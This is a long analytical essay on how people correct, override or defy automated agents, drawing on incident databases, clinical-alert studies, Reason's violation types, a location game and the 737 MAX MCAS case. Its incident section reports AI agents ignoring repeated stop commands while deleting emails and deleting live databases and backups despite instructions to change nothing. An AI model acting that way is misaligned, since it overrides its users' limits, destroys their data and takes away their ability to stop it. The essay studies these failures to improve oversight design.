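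Some people do not take over because they have stopped watching. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2016 crash in which a Tesla driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. His hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car drove under a lorry crossing the road, and he died.

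Finally, a person who takes over may lose the agent's help. In the bike-hire experiment, people who rejected the model had to forecast without seeing its output. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had been able to see its forecasts. The model was usually more accurate than the people, but some people who saw its forecasts could spot and correct its mistakes.

### The argument against all-or-nothing control

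Woods and Sarter think an agent is poorly designed if people can interrupt it only by taking over the whole problem. They compare this design to an agent that says "either you do it or I'll do it". An agent left in charge gets no benefit from what the person knows, even on problems it handles badly. A person who takes over usually starts in the middle of a worsening situation, without the tools that would have helped them.

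Showing people the agent's reasoning does not solve this if they still cannot change one part of its solution. Woods and Sarter want people to keep working with the agent and direct it, sometimes by specifying a few decisions in detail and sometimes by broadly correcting the whole approach. They admit that a system that allows both is difficult to design.

Few people seem to want full automation or full manual control. When Pochampally and colleagues surveyed 64 students before their study, 42% were comfortable sharing control with a system and 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help. Only 6% wanted to delegate everything, and 5% wanted to do everything themselves.

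There is also some evidence that good automation can provide what people value in manual control. Bainbridge describes a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues in which operators of more controllable processes had less stress and better health, whether they worked by hand or through adequate automation. The study found only correlations, so healthier workplaces may simply have had better equipment.

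A small correction can keep someone from taking over, as the illustrative decision rule shows. Working by hand scored 6 and following the opaque agent scored 5. Suppose the person can now correct the agent's output. Her estimate of the chance of success rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and making corrections adds 0.5 to the 2 points already deducted for interpreting the agent. Using the agent now scores 6.5 (0.9 × 10 − 2.5), so she keeps using it even though it is no easier to understand.

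### Directability in one task

Directability offers an alternative to a full takeover. Suppose a school secretary asks an agent to arrange a parents' evening for 60 families. The agent plans to read the families' requests, build a timetable, book the rooms and email everyone. Its draft timetable requires a mother with two children to be in two buildings at 6.20.

With all-or-nothing control, the secretary can accept the timetable or arrange the evening herself. At three minutes per family, that would take three hours. A more directable agent would give her these options:

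| Control | What the secretary does | What the agent still does |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the plan | Adds a pause before the emails go out | Builds the timetable and books the rooms |
| Fix a constraint | Requires at least ten minutes between one family's appointments | Rebuilds the timetable within that limit |
| Do one step | Phones a recently bereaved family and agrees on 5.30 | Works around their appointment |
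| Hand back | Marks the call as done and restarts the agent | Checks the timetable and emails the other 59 families |

These changes might take her 15 minutes. They let her use what she knows about the families and keep the agent's help with the other bookings.

Each control also depends on something the secretary may not see. The pause has to come before the emails go out, the agent has to treat the ten-minute gap as a firm limit, and it must not move the bereaved family when it restarts. Otherwise she only appears to have control, and may not discover the problem until parents complain.

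### Missing controls in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues looked for failures like these in two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates and checking the news reports behind each record, they had 695 incidents in which a deployed agent's interaction with people went wrong.

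Two of the researchers read 200 of these incidents and grouped similar failures, and the team revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They ended up with 12 failure modes. An incident could have more than one. They also recorded whether a person had been involved in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent had taken the lead (high autonomy):

| Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
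|---|---|---|
| People did not know they were dealing with an AI, or what its role was | 88 | 25 |
| They could not tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| They could not see what the agent was doing or would do (limited visibility) | 38 | 19 |
| They could not easily pause, redirect or limit it (insufficient control) | 81 | 36 |
| The agent went beyond what they had asked | 261 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had an effect | 152 | 38 |
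| People saw a failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or properly correct the harm | 42 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifted over time | 56 | 13 |
| Its permissions spread to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| People became unhealthily dependent on it | 54 | 5 |

The databases contain more than twice as many cases of insufficient control as of limited visibility, but this does not show that control is the bigger problem. A journalist can easily report that someone shouted at a device and it carried on, but a user who never saw what an agent did cannot report it. The 152 undetected errors are also partly visibility problems. Wang and colleagues warn that the counts do not measure how common each failure is in use.

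The search also missed some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked up and found that 23 qualified, which suggests it missed around 230 in total. None of the 23 needed a new failure mode, so the list of modes seems more reliable than the numbers. The incidents involve a wide range of systems, from voice assistants and chatbots to coding agents. Most of the high-autonomy cases are recent, so some differences between the two levels may reflect newer products as well as greater autonomy.

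The individual cases show how few options people had. When the design company Figma found that a tool kept producing copies of Apple's Weather app, it disabled the whole feature. Microsoft limited the length of all conversations with its Bing chatbot after the chatbot told a journalist it loved him. These decisions were up to the companies, and the journalist himself had been unable to steer the chatbot back to ordinary searches.

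Other users had to stop the system another way. A safety researcher at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It kept going, and had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. When a voice assistant in Germany started playing loud music at two in the morning, its owner was away and could not turn it off remotely. The neighbours called the police, who unplugged it.

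Setting a limit beforehand did not always work either. A company founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, but it deleted the company's live database. Wang and colleagues argue that an instruction typed into the chat is only another request for the agent to consider. The school secretary's ten-minute rule would be safer if the timetable software rejected any appointment that broke it.

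For very fast actions, a limit set in advance may be the only useful control. A coding agent running in Cursor deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds. No user could have understood what was happening and taken over in that time. An approval step would have helped only if it covered that action and the person read the request. A way to undo an action also has to exist beforehand, because an agent that deletes the backups removes the means of recovery.

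### Taking control temporarily

Some lorries have an assistant that brakes automatically to prevent collisions. It can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just in front, so some drivers switch it off near slip roads and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, suggests a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, with a signal when it comes back on.

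Herrmann calls this kind of temporary change an intervention, and says a system has intervenability if it supports such changes properly. He distinguishes six levels of intervention by how much planning they require. At the simpler levels, for example, the driver of a self-parking car can pause it while a group of children passes, steer it herself around the soil at the base of a tree, or tell it to turn sooner than usual this time. At the higher levels, a person changes a setting to see what happens, changes how the system will behave during a future period, or coordinates changes to several connected systems.

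People can try to understand an agent by changing its settings, without taking over its job. Herrmann imagines a plant operator who gets a warning that a pump is about to fail. She has a spare ready, so she leaves the old pump running to see whether the warning was right. She could also raise the alarm threshold and check whether the system would still have caught past failures. If people sometimes ignore an agent to learn about it, a control that lets them experiment safely might be more useful than another explanation.

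An emergency stop is a poor substitute for these controls. Restarting a process can be slow and expensive, so people may let it run or find a workaround even when they think something is wrong. Without a smaller control, people may therefore leave an agent alone for too long as well as take over too readily.

Herrmann derived the six levels by analysis and did not test them on users. A lorry driver who has forgotten the timer may also be surprised when control returns automatically and the assistant brakes again, just as pilots miss mode changes shown on the display. If drivers press the button at every slip road, the assistant should be fixed, as Herrmann recommends.

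### Knowing when and what to correct

A person needs to notice a problem before any of these controls can help. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well coding agents do routine research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those averages across the group.

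The agent used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the test counted as correct. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent reached the answer. A pause button or a request to approve the result would probably not have helped, because the result did not look wrong.

Passi and Singh argue that effective intervention requires knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, and control over how it works. They found that the builders of the agents they studied mostly provided ways to intervene and some control, but gave less attention to users' knowledge and observation of the agent. Adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than giving a useful account of the agent's work.

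This qualifies the forecasting results. People may use a model more when they can adjust it, even if they don't understand it, but understanding it affects how good their adjustments are. The limit of 50 bikes kept a bad adjustment from doing much harm, but no such limit protects a scientist who changes an analysis without knowing what the agent did.

A well-chosen display can make some errors quick to spot. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so the lines showing their positions should move in opposite directions. The lead researcher could glance at a graph to see whether an agent was analysing the right movement. But the graph would still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which is an easy mistake when moving data between a program that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

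Detailed instructions can prevent some errors, but someone has to write them. In a small experiment at the laboratory, an agent did slightly better with an instruction that spelled out the method than with a brief one, but the detailed version cost more to run. If the scientist has to specify every step, she has done much of the intellectual work herself, and the agent only carries out the steps.

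### Whether the agent follows the correction

Users often change a request after an agent has started. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well six AI models handle such changes in 165 web tasks. They interrupted each task 60% of the way through an earlier run, with a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. The agent then had to continue from where it was.

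When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks. Without the message, it would have met the final request in only 13%. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed less than a quarter with the message. Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the interruption, so the agents that adapted generally did not have to start again.

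Zou and colleagues compared these runs with runs that never received the message, but not with runs that had the full request from the start. Some of the failures may therefore be due to task difficulty rather than the interruption. The models date from 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

An added requirement sometimes caused an agent to fail a task it would otherwise have completed. This happened between one and five times per model, which Zou and colleagues consider rare, but few runs would have succeeded without the added requirement. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of 22 such runs, and Mistral Large 3 failed five of 14. These numbers are too small for a reliable comparison, but they suggest that correcting a weaker agent can carry a real risk.

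In one task, a user asked an agent to compare the walking and driving times to a university, then added partway through that the journey should start at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" box, so it compared times for the wrong journey. A user who notices this may well decide it is easier to look up the route herself.

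## How non-compliance differs from defiance

A user who gives up on an agent and looks up a route herself may be defying it, or she may have wanted its answer and been unable to get a correct one. The agent's records may look the same in both cases, so we have to find out why she gave up.

### Six questions

Suppose a hotel's scheduling software sends a housekeeper a message to clean room 214 next, and two hours later the room is still dirty. Six questions cover most of the possible reasons:

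| Question | What a "no" might look like |
|---|---|
| Did the instruction arrive? | She was in the basement laundry, where her phone has no signal |
| Did she understand it? | She thought the "R" after the room number meant that the guest had refused cleaning |
| Could she carry it out? | The guest was asleep and had bolted the door |
| Did she think it served the shared goal? | The goal was to have rooms ready for new arrivals, and she knew the guest in 214 was staying another night |
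| Did she share the goal? | The software was keeping the wage bill down, and she wanted the overtime |
| Did she accept the software's claim to direct her? | She takes instructions from the head housekeeper and thinks software has no business giving them |

A housekeeper who leaves a room dirty is defying the software only if the answer to the last question is "no" and she received the message, understood it and could get into the room. Even if she rejects the software's claim, she may have missed the message because of poor signal. The signal then explains the dirty room, whatever she would have done if she had read the message.

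Thinking an instruction is foolish is different from thinking the agent has no right to give it. An employee may carry out a plan she considers wasteful because her manager has the right to decide, and she may refuse a sensible plan because it came from somebody else's manager.

Suppose a housekeeper agrees that the software sets the order of the rooms and knows that room 214 is next, but takes her break first. Most people would call this disobedience, but it isn't defiance, because she doesn't dispute the software's authority and would probably be embarrassed if someone asked her about the room. A reminder might well get her to clean it, but would only annoy a colleague who objects to taking orders from software.

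### What older distinctions add

Chester Barnard, the president of an American telephone company, argued in 1938 that people accept an order as authoritative only when they understand it, believe it is compatible with the organisation's purpose and with their own interests as a whole, and are mentally and physically able to comply.

These conditions closely match the questions about understanding, ability and goals. In Barnard's theory, authority depends on the person who receives the order, so he did not list a right to command as a further condition. The theory usefully makes whoever gives orders responsible for making them acceptable. But it also blurs the distinction between non-compliance and defiance, because a misunderstood order and a rejected one both lack authority.

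Barnard also described a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a person will accept without consciously questioning the authority behind them. The zone is wider for people who gain much more from taking part than they give up. A driver may let a satnav choose every turn but would not take it seriously if it told her to skip lunch. Cargo's players had paid for an hour of fun, and the Instructor could offer them only credits they could find without it, so they had little reason to accept its instructions without question.

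The psychologist James Reason distinguished errors from violations. Errors include slips and lapses, in which a person fails to carry out what they intend, and mistakes, in which the plan is wrong. Violations are deliberate departures from rules or safe practice. Reason also looked at the conditions behind both, which often result from decisions by the people who write and enforce the rules. *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, a study of COVID-19 rules in the United Kingdom, applies his distinction.

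A deliberate violation need not be defiance, because people can break rules in order to do their job. Reason explains in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that he became interested in violations after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. One operator accidentally let the reactor's power fall too low. In the last half-hour, the operators also deliberately broke important safety procedures, but everything they did in that time was consistent with their goal of repeatedly testing an electrical device.

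Errors and violations also tend to have different causes. According to *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants*, violations depend more on attitudes and other social and psychological factors, while errors depend more on how well people process and organise information. If this also holds for people who work with automated agents, a clearer display should prevent more errors than violations.

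Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018), in *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, interviewed 24 pharmacy staff in England and Wales about times when they had knowingly broken procedures. They sorted 31 violations into four types that Reason had helped to define:

| Type | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A shortcut that people take regularly | 14 | Dispensing from a local surgery's unsigned prescriptions |
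| Situational | A response to organisational failings that seems essential to get the job done | 8 | Skipping some accuracy checks when short of staff |
| Exceptional | A rare response to an emergency or abnormal situation | 5 | Giving a dying patient controlled drugs that were past their expiry date |
| Optimising | An attempt to improve on rules that seem too restrictive | 4 | Repeatedly selling a patient medicine meant for short-term use |

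Staff talked mostly about workload, patients' needs and keeping customers, and much less about who had the right to set procedures. One pharmacist did not report a mistake with a controlled drug because an area manager had said not to. The pharmacist was following an instruction, though it might look like defiance to someone who knew only the procedure.

The interviews may make violations look more benign than they are. People tend to give sympathetic reasons for their own behaviour, and the researchers had warned participants that they would report any patient harm the pharmacy did not already know about. Still, *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, a paper on surgery, also describes almost all violations as well intended or as essential workarounds. It adds that they can cause serious harm when people accept a known risk. One of its examples is a surgeon who keeps operating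 despite knowing a glove has a hole.

Medicine has a similar distinction for patients who do not take their drugs as prescribed. Unintentional non-adherence includes forgetting a dose or being unable to open the bottle. Intentional non-adherence includes stopping a drug because it causes dizziness. Even intentional non-adherence need not be defiance, because a prescription is not an order and a patient can generally refuse treatment, for good or bad reasons. Many automated agents are closer to doctors than to managers in this respect.

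Intentional and unintentional non-adherence are sometimes hard to separate. A patient who doubts that her tablets are helping may also be more likely to forget them.

### When doctors override alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug they order could be dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to it or takes another drug that interacts with it. Doctors often override the warning and keep the order. Researchers can then check the patient's records and judge whether the doctor was right, so these overrides are unusually good evidence of how often non-compliance is justified.

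Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists, doctors and other reviewers assessed many of these overrides against guidelines and patients' records. The share they approved varied widely:

| Type of alert | Share of overrides that reviewers approved, from lowest to highest study |
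|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 0% to 84% |

These ranges come from individual studies, and the review's own summary differs for some types. Common reasons for overriding an allergy alert were that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that the doctor would monitor the patient. All five studies that looked at adverse drug effects linked inappropriate overrides to more of these effects.

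Sometimes most overrides are unjustified, even within one type of alert. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, one of the studies in the review, reviewers approved only 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) of alerts about kidney function. Most of the approved overrides involved a temporary drop or fluctuation in kidney function.

The quality of the alerts also makes a difference. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, examined 382 alerts from a busy emergency department in Seoul. They judged both whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately:

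| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant alert** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Irrelevant alert** | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors overrode 355 of the alerts, and the reviewers thought 340 of those overrides (96%) were justified. But doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. Their record was good mainly because so few alerts were worth following, and a doctor who ignored every alert would have done about as well.

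Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so relevant alerts may be more common elsewhere. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less on whether doctors had responded appropriately (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If experts with the full medical record find these judgments hard, an agent with only a log is unlikely to do better.

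The log was misleading about compliance too. It recorded doctors as following 182 of the 382 alerts, but they had often removed a prescription and then reordered it within 48 hours. The final count was 355 overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 were really overrides.

Removing false alarms helps, but some of the remaining overrides are still appropriate. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied clinics that had already removed many unhelpful warnings about drug interactions. They reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

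The software required these clinicians to select a reason, but the reason often didn't match what they did next. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician said they would monitor the patient as recommended, but they did so in only 43. Some may have forgotten, while others may have chosen a reason just to get past the screen. In another 80 overrides, the clinician selected "other" without explanation, though the patient's notes contained a possible reason in 70 of them.

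Some overrides postpone a decision instead of rejecting the advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of these cases, they said they would first measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Slight and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt that they always did. But if a doctor suspects a reading is wrong, taking another is a sensible response to the alert, even though the software records it as an override.

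A doctor with a good reason to override an alert understands it and could follow it, but does not think doing so would help the patient. That is not defiance if the doctor accepts the software as a legitimate source of warnings. The reviewers in these studies judged whether an override was right for the patient, not whether the doctor accepted the software's authority. A careless override can therefore be inappropriate without being defiant, and a doctor who resents the software may still be right to overrule it. A 2026 review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, warns against treating an override as a synonym for fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

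### Cases that are harder to classify

The Cargo team that tested disobedience first compared what had happened to different players. One player said, "You get told off but you still get the points." He then suggested that one person disobey the Instructor, another follow it "religiously", and the rest more or less do what it said. A teammate who had already disobeyed was told to carry on and see what happened.

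The players who disobeyed as part of this plan did so deliberately, since they understood their instructions and could have followed them. But they were testing whether disobedience had consequences, and so how seriously to take the Instructor. They had not decided to reject the Instructor's right to direct them, and the team kept one player fully obedient, which would have made little sense as rebellion.

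Other players accepted the Instructor's authority even when they didn't follow its instructions. Some went with their team to a different station from the one it had recommended, then refused to check in there, giving up possible credits. One explained, "I am not going to cash in here", because the Instructor had named another place. Moran and colleagues found that players often recognised the Instructor's authority without trusting it, and one player compared the game to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience.

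People can also fail to comply without making a fresh decision. Suppose a driver decided two years ago to switch off her car's lane-keeping system because it had tugged at the wheel in some roadworks, and she still switches it off every morning out of habit. She may have no objection to the system and may not know that an update has fixed the fault.

Repeated false alarms can have the same effect on clinicians. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians miss alerts that could prevent harm. Park and colleagues suggest that habit may explain why doctors in Seoul overrode relevant alerts. A doctor who dismisses a warning out of habit has not really taken in its content, even if she could have explained it a moment later, so she understood it less than her click suggests.

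Platform workers who work around an algorithm usually do so deliberately. Suppose a delivery app allows four minutes for each parcel, and the lift in a block of flats is broken. To keep the timer from running out, a courier marks the parcels as delivered before she climbs the stairs. *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, would class this as a situational violation, because an obstacle in the work led to it. If the lift were working and she did the same to finish early, it would be a routine violation. In either case, she may still accept the app's authority to direct her.

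Now suppose that drivers outside an airport all log off together so that their app will detect a shortage and raise fares. This is closer to defiance, but the drivers may have different motives, which we cannot infer from their coordinated action. One may think that software has no right to set his pay. Another may be happy for software to set it at a higher rate, in which case he is bargaining over a conflict of goals.

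The drivers also show that not all resistance to agents comes from a failure to understand them. Their plan depends on knowing how the app responds to a shortage, so making the app more transparent might help more drivers use the same plan.

### Objections to the distinction

People rarely disconnect an autopilot or close an app by accident, but the non-compliance that results may still be unintended, because a person can intend an action without intending everything that follows from it. For example, a pilot who disconnects the autopilot to level the wings may also interrupt the autopilot's planned descent without having formed any view about the descent.

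The objection does expose a weakness in how Moran and colleagues word their recommendation. They warn against assuming that people ignore an agent on purpose, but some people do, like the driver who muted her satnav. Even so, those people may accept the agent's authority to direct them.

A second worry is that this way of thinking patronises people who really are defiant by assuming they are confused. If the housekeeper objects to taking orders from software, a tutorial on how to read its messages would insult her and let the hotel avoid discussing her objection. The six questions help only if whoever uses them is willing to accept "no" as the answer to the last one.

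Defiance can also be the right response. The pharmacist who concealed a mistake on the area manager's instructions was very uncomfortable but felt unable to refuse. Refusing would have been better for patient safety, and it would have been defiance if the pharmacist had denied that a manager had the authority to give such an order. According to *Barnard's Regret*, Barnard later came to believe that moral responsibility and accountability might guide people in organisations more powerfully than executive authority.

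In an emergency, the reason for non-compliance may not matter. If a forklift driver does not stop when a warehouse system sounds a stop alarm, the colleague in his path is in the same danger whether the driver missed the alarm or resented it. The system should cut the forklift's power if it can, just as TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, has to respond to what the other aircraft does, whatever the crew's reasons.

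The reason a driver didn't stop matters again once there is time for a second instruction. A driver who missed the alarm may stop if it sounds again more loudly, but one who heard it and refused probably won't. The reason also matters after the emergency, because a louder speaker can fix a quiet alarm but not a dispute over who controls the forklifts.

Defiance presupposes an authority that an automated agent may not have. In *What is the problem with authority*, Owens defines commanding someone as communicating an intention to obligate them by that very communication. Such a command is binding only if the speaker has the authority to create the obligation. A satnav has no such authority over a driver, so if she ignores "turn left", she is declining advice, much as she might with a passenger who prefers another road.

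This objection is largely right, and it makes defiance rarer still. The definition refers to an agent's claim to direct someone because a person can reject a claim whether or not it is valid. But many agents make no such claim, and when people do have to follow an agent's instructions, the authority usually comes from somewhere else. International rules require pilots to follow TCAS, and an employer can require staff to follow scheduling software. The housekeeper may therefore be objecting to the hotel's choice to hand the decision to software, not to the software itself.

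### When a machine refuses a person

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that an autonomous machine should also sometimes refuse a person's order, but that it must give reasons. In some cases, the user should then be able to override the refusal.

Briggs and Scheutz proposed five tests for a robot deciding whether to accept an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to do it, whether it can do it now given its other goals, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing it would break any norms. When software tells a housekeeper to clean a room, the tests of knowledge and capacity resemble asking whether she could clean it. The test of social role is the closest to asking whether she accepts the software's claim to direct her, since a robot might know how to do something and be free to do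 it but have no duty to the person asking.

Most of the refusals that Slavkovik and colleagues imagine are not defiance either. A household robot does not fetch a sandwich because its battery is flat or there is no food in the house. A nursing robot leaves one patient's request for water to help another who may be having a cardiac arrest. A cleaning robot leaves a spill because another robot is due to clean that floor. Their proposed rules for overriding a refusal depend on the reason:

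| Reason for the refusal | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It would be illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The machine has something more important to do, or another agent is responsible | In an emergency |

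This is a position paper, and Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the rules on a working machine. The rule about illegal and unethical tasks is also hard to reconcile with the rest. They would not let a user override a refusal that protects bystanders, partly because bystanders cannot consent to the risk. But they would let a user override a robot's refusal to send phishing emails, even though the recipients would not have consented either. The user would first have to go through a structured dialogue, understand that sending the emails broke a norm, and accept liability.

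When an instruction is not followed, it is reasonable to expect more explanation from a machine than from a person. Slavkovik and colleagues regard even autonomous machines as tools for carrying out people's will, so a user who gives an order can expect an explanation when the machine does not follow it. The housekeeper does not owe the scheduling software an explanation, though she may owe one to the hotel.

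A machine can also record what it attempted and which check failed, whereas the housekeeper would have to stop work to explain herself. If the software made her choose a reason from a list before going on to the next room, she might pick whichever was at the top.

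## What happens when a system misreads non-compliance

Cargo's players could not tell the Instructor why they had gone to a station other than the one it recommended. If a player checked in at another live station, the program phoned her, named the place she had missed and asked, "Do you not trust me Sally Smith?"

### The Instructor's rebukes

The rule behind this call was based only on where a player had checked in. She might have misheard the address, lost an argument with her team or suspected a trap, but the call suggested distrust in every case.

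Moran and colleagues describe a player who cannot make out the place name in her call and passes the phone to a teammate. The teammate tells her the call is asking whether she distrusts the Instructor, because she didn't go to Photographique. "Oh! Is it Photographique, I cannot hear what they say!" she replies. She may well have misheard the original recommendation too, in which case the program questioned her trust when she had only failed to hear it over the street noise.

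Players who had followed the last recommendation heard the name of another safe station. The standard rebuke also left out this useful information and named only the station the player had skipped.

Some players found the calls upsetting. One described being told off as "quite intimidating" and felt a bit worried afterwards. Others wondered whether they would face a penalty or stop getting calls. This worry made some players more obedient, and they argued strongly for the whole team to go where the Instructor said. But one player found the Instructor "a bit too insistent" and began to suspect a trick.

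Players who refused to check in at a station the Instructor had not named did so partly to avoid another rebuke. This worked because the program registered their location only when they swiped a card.

Moran and colleagues concluded that "manners matter". They thought that phoning players and using their real names strongly affected how willing the players were to engage. The question about trust also significantly changed how players decided to proceed, although the examples show that it affected them in different ways. A call that repeated the station's name and said that credits were still available there would have helped the player who misheard, without accusing anyone.

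### Designers who called crews "erratic"

Woods and Sarter heard a similar judgement from aircraft designers who had seen evidence of breakdowns between crews and automation. Some designers said the system had "performed as designed". Others called the crews' behaviour "erratic" or blamed "brain burps", random lapses by otherwise skilled people. Some thought the design was logical and the pilots who struggled with it were too old or too afraid of computers. These remarks are also paraphrases, and they do not show how common each reaction was.

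The Instructor's rule was based on the assumption that people were refusing, whereas these designers assumed they were incompetent. Both assumptions locate the problem in the person. If crews are erratic, the obvious remedies are to retrain them, write stricter procedures or give them less to do. Human performance contributes to about 70% to 75% of aviation mishaps, and Woods and Sarter say some people take this figure as support for such remedies.

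Retraining leaves part of the problem unsolved. A course may help pilots keep track of the automation's modes, but it does not make the mode labels easier to follow. Woods and Sarter argue that remedial training "will not change the basic vulnerabilities created by the complexity".

They also describe pressures that discouraged better feedback. Changing a design could expose a company to financial and competitive risk, and regulators had already approved the old one. Trainers wanted designers to simplify the system, and designers wanted trainers to prepare pilots better for its complexity. Airlines were also shortening their courses, and one training manager complained that manufacturers were building a system that took more time to teach than the airline had.

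Woods and Sarter base their argument on many conversations and incidents, and do not trace one fault from the word "erratic" through a retraining course to the next accident. They acknowledge that designers faced constraints, and they want pilots to have more practice as well as better displays. The Boeing 737 MAX record shows in more detail what can happen when a design depends on pilots reacting as expected.

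### How the 737 MAX undid its pilots' corrections

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser's angle, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column to hold the nose steady. On the 737 they can trim with an electric switch on the control wheel.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to the US aviation regulator's summary of its review (FAA, 2020), MCAS operated only with the autopilot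 off and the wing flaps retracted, so it acted only when pilots were flying by hand.

Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Indonesian investigators listed the lack of information about how to handle MCAS failures among the causes of the first MAX crash, as reported in The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019).

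That crash was Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. One of its two sensors read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS used the faulty one. The original software then worked like this:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. A full movement took about nine seconds.
2. A pilot pressed the trim switch, which stopped MCAS and raised the nose again.
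3. The pilot released the switch, which reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS began another full movement from wherever the stabiliser now was.

The faulty sensor always showed a steep angle, so each correction led to another push. If a pilot reversed only two degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be two degrees out of place after four rounds.

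According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US accident investigators, the crew countered the first automatic movement and then a second. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS from acting, but they had no reason to know that. After they retracted the flaps, the automatic movements resumed and occurred more than 20 times in six minutes.

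The captain handed control to the first officer about a minute before the end. The flight recorder shows about 23 seconds of automatic nose-down trim between then and the final activation, and about ten seconds of nose-up trim from the first officer. At one point he pulled on the column with 93 pounds of force. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The reset rule makes some sense if the sensor is right, because a pilot in a tight turn might adjust the trim and still need MCAS to make the column heavier. But when a pilot keeps trimming against MCAS, that is good evidence of a fault, and the original software did not use it.

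Pulling on the column did not stop MCAS. On every earlier Boeing, moving the column was enough to stop a runaway stabiliser, according to an international review of the aircraft's certification quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019). MCAS could hardly use that safeguard, because it was designed for manoeuvres in which the pilot is already pulling back.

The MAX crews already had manual control, and MCAS acted against it without giving them any instruction they could have ignored. The case resembles Cargo because both systems assigned one fixed meaning to an action. For the Instructor's program, that action was a check-in at the wrong station, and for MCAS it was the release of a switch.

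### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's safety assessment did consider what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It rated this hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on assumptions about pilots that were consistent with the regulator's guidance. The NTSB found that the crews of three flights with faulty sensor readings did not respond as Boeing had assumed:

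| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement | It came amid several other warnings, and no crew immediately began the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |
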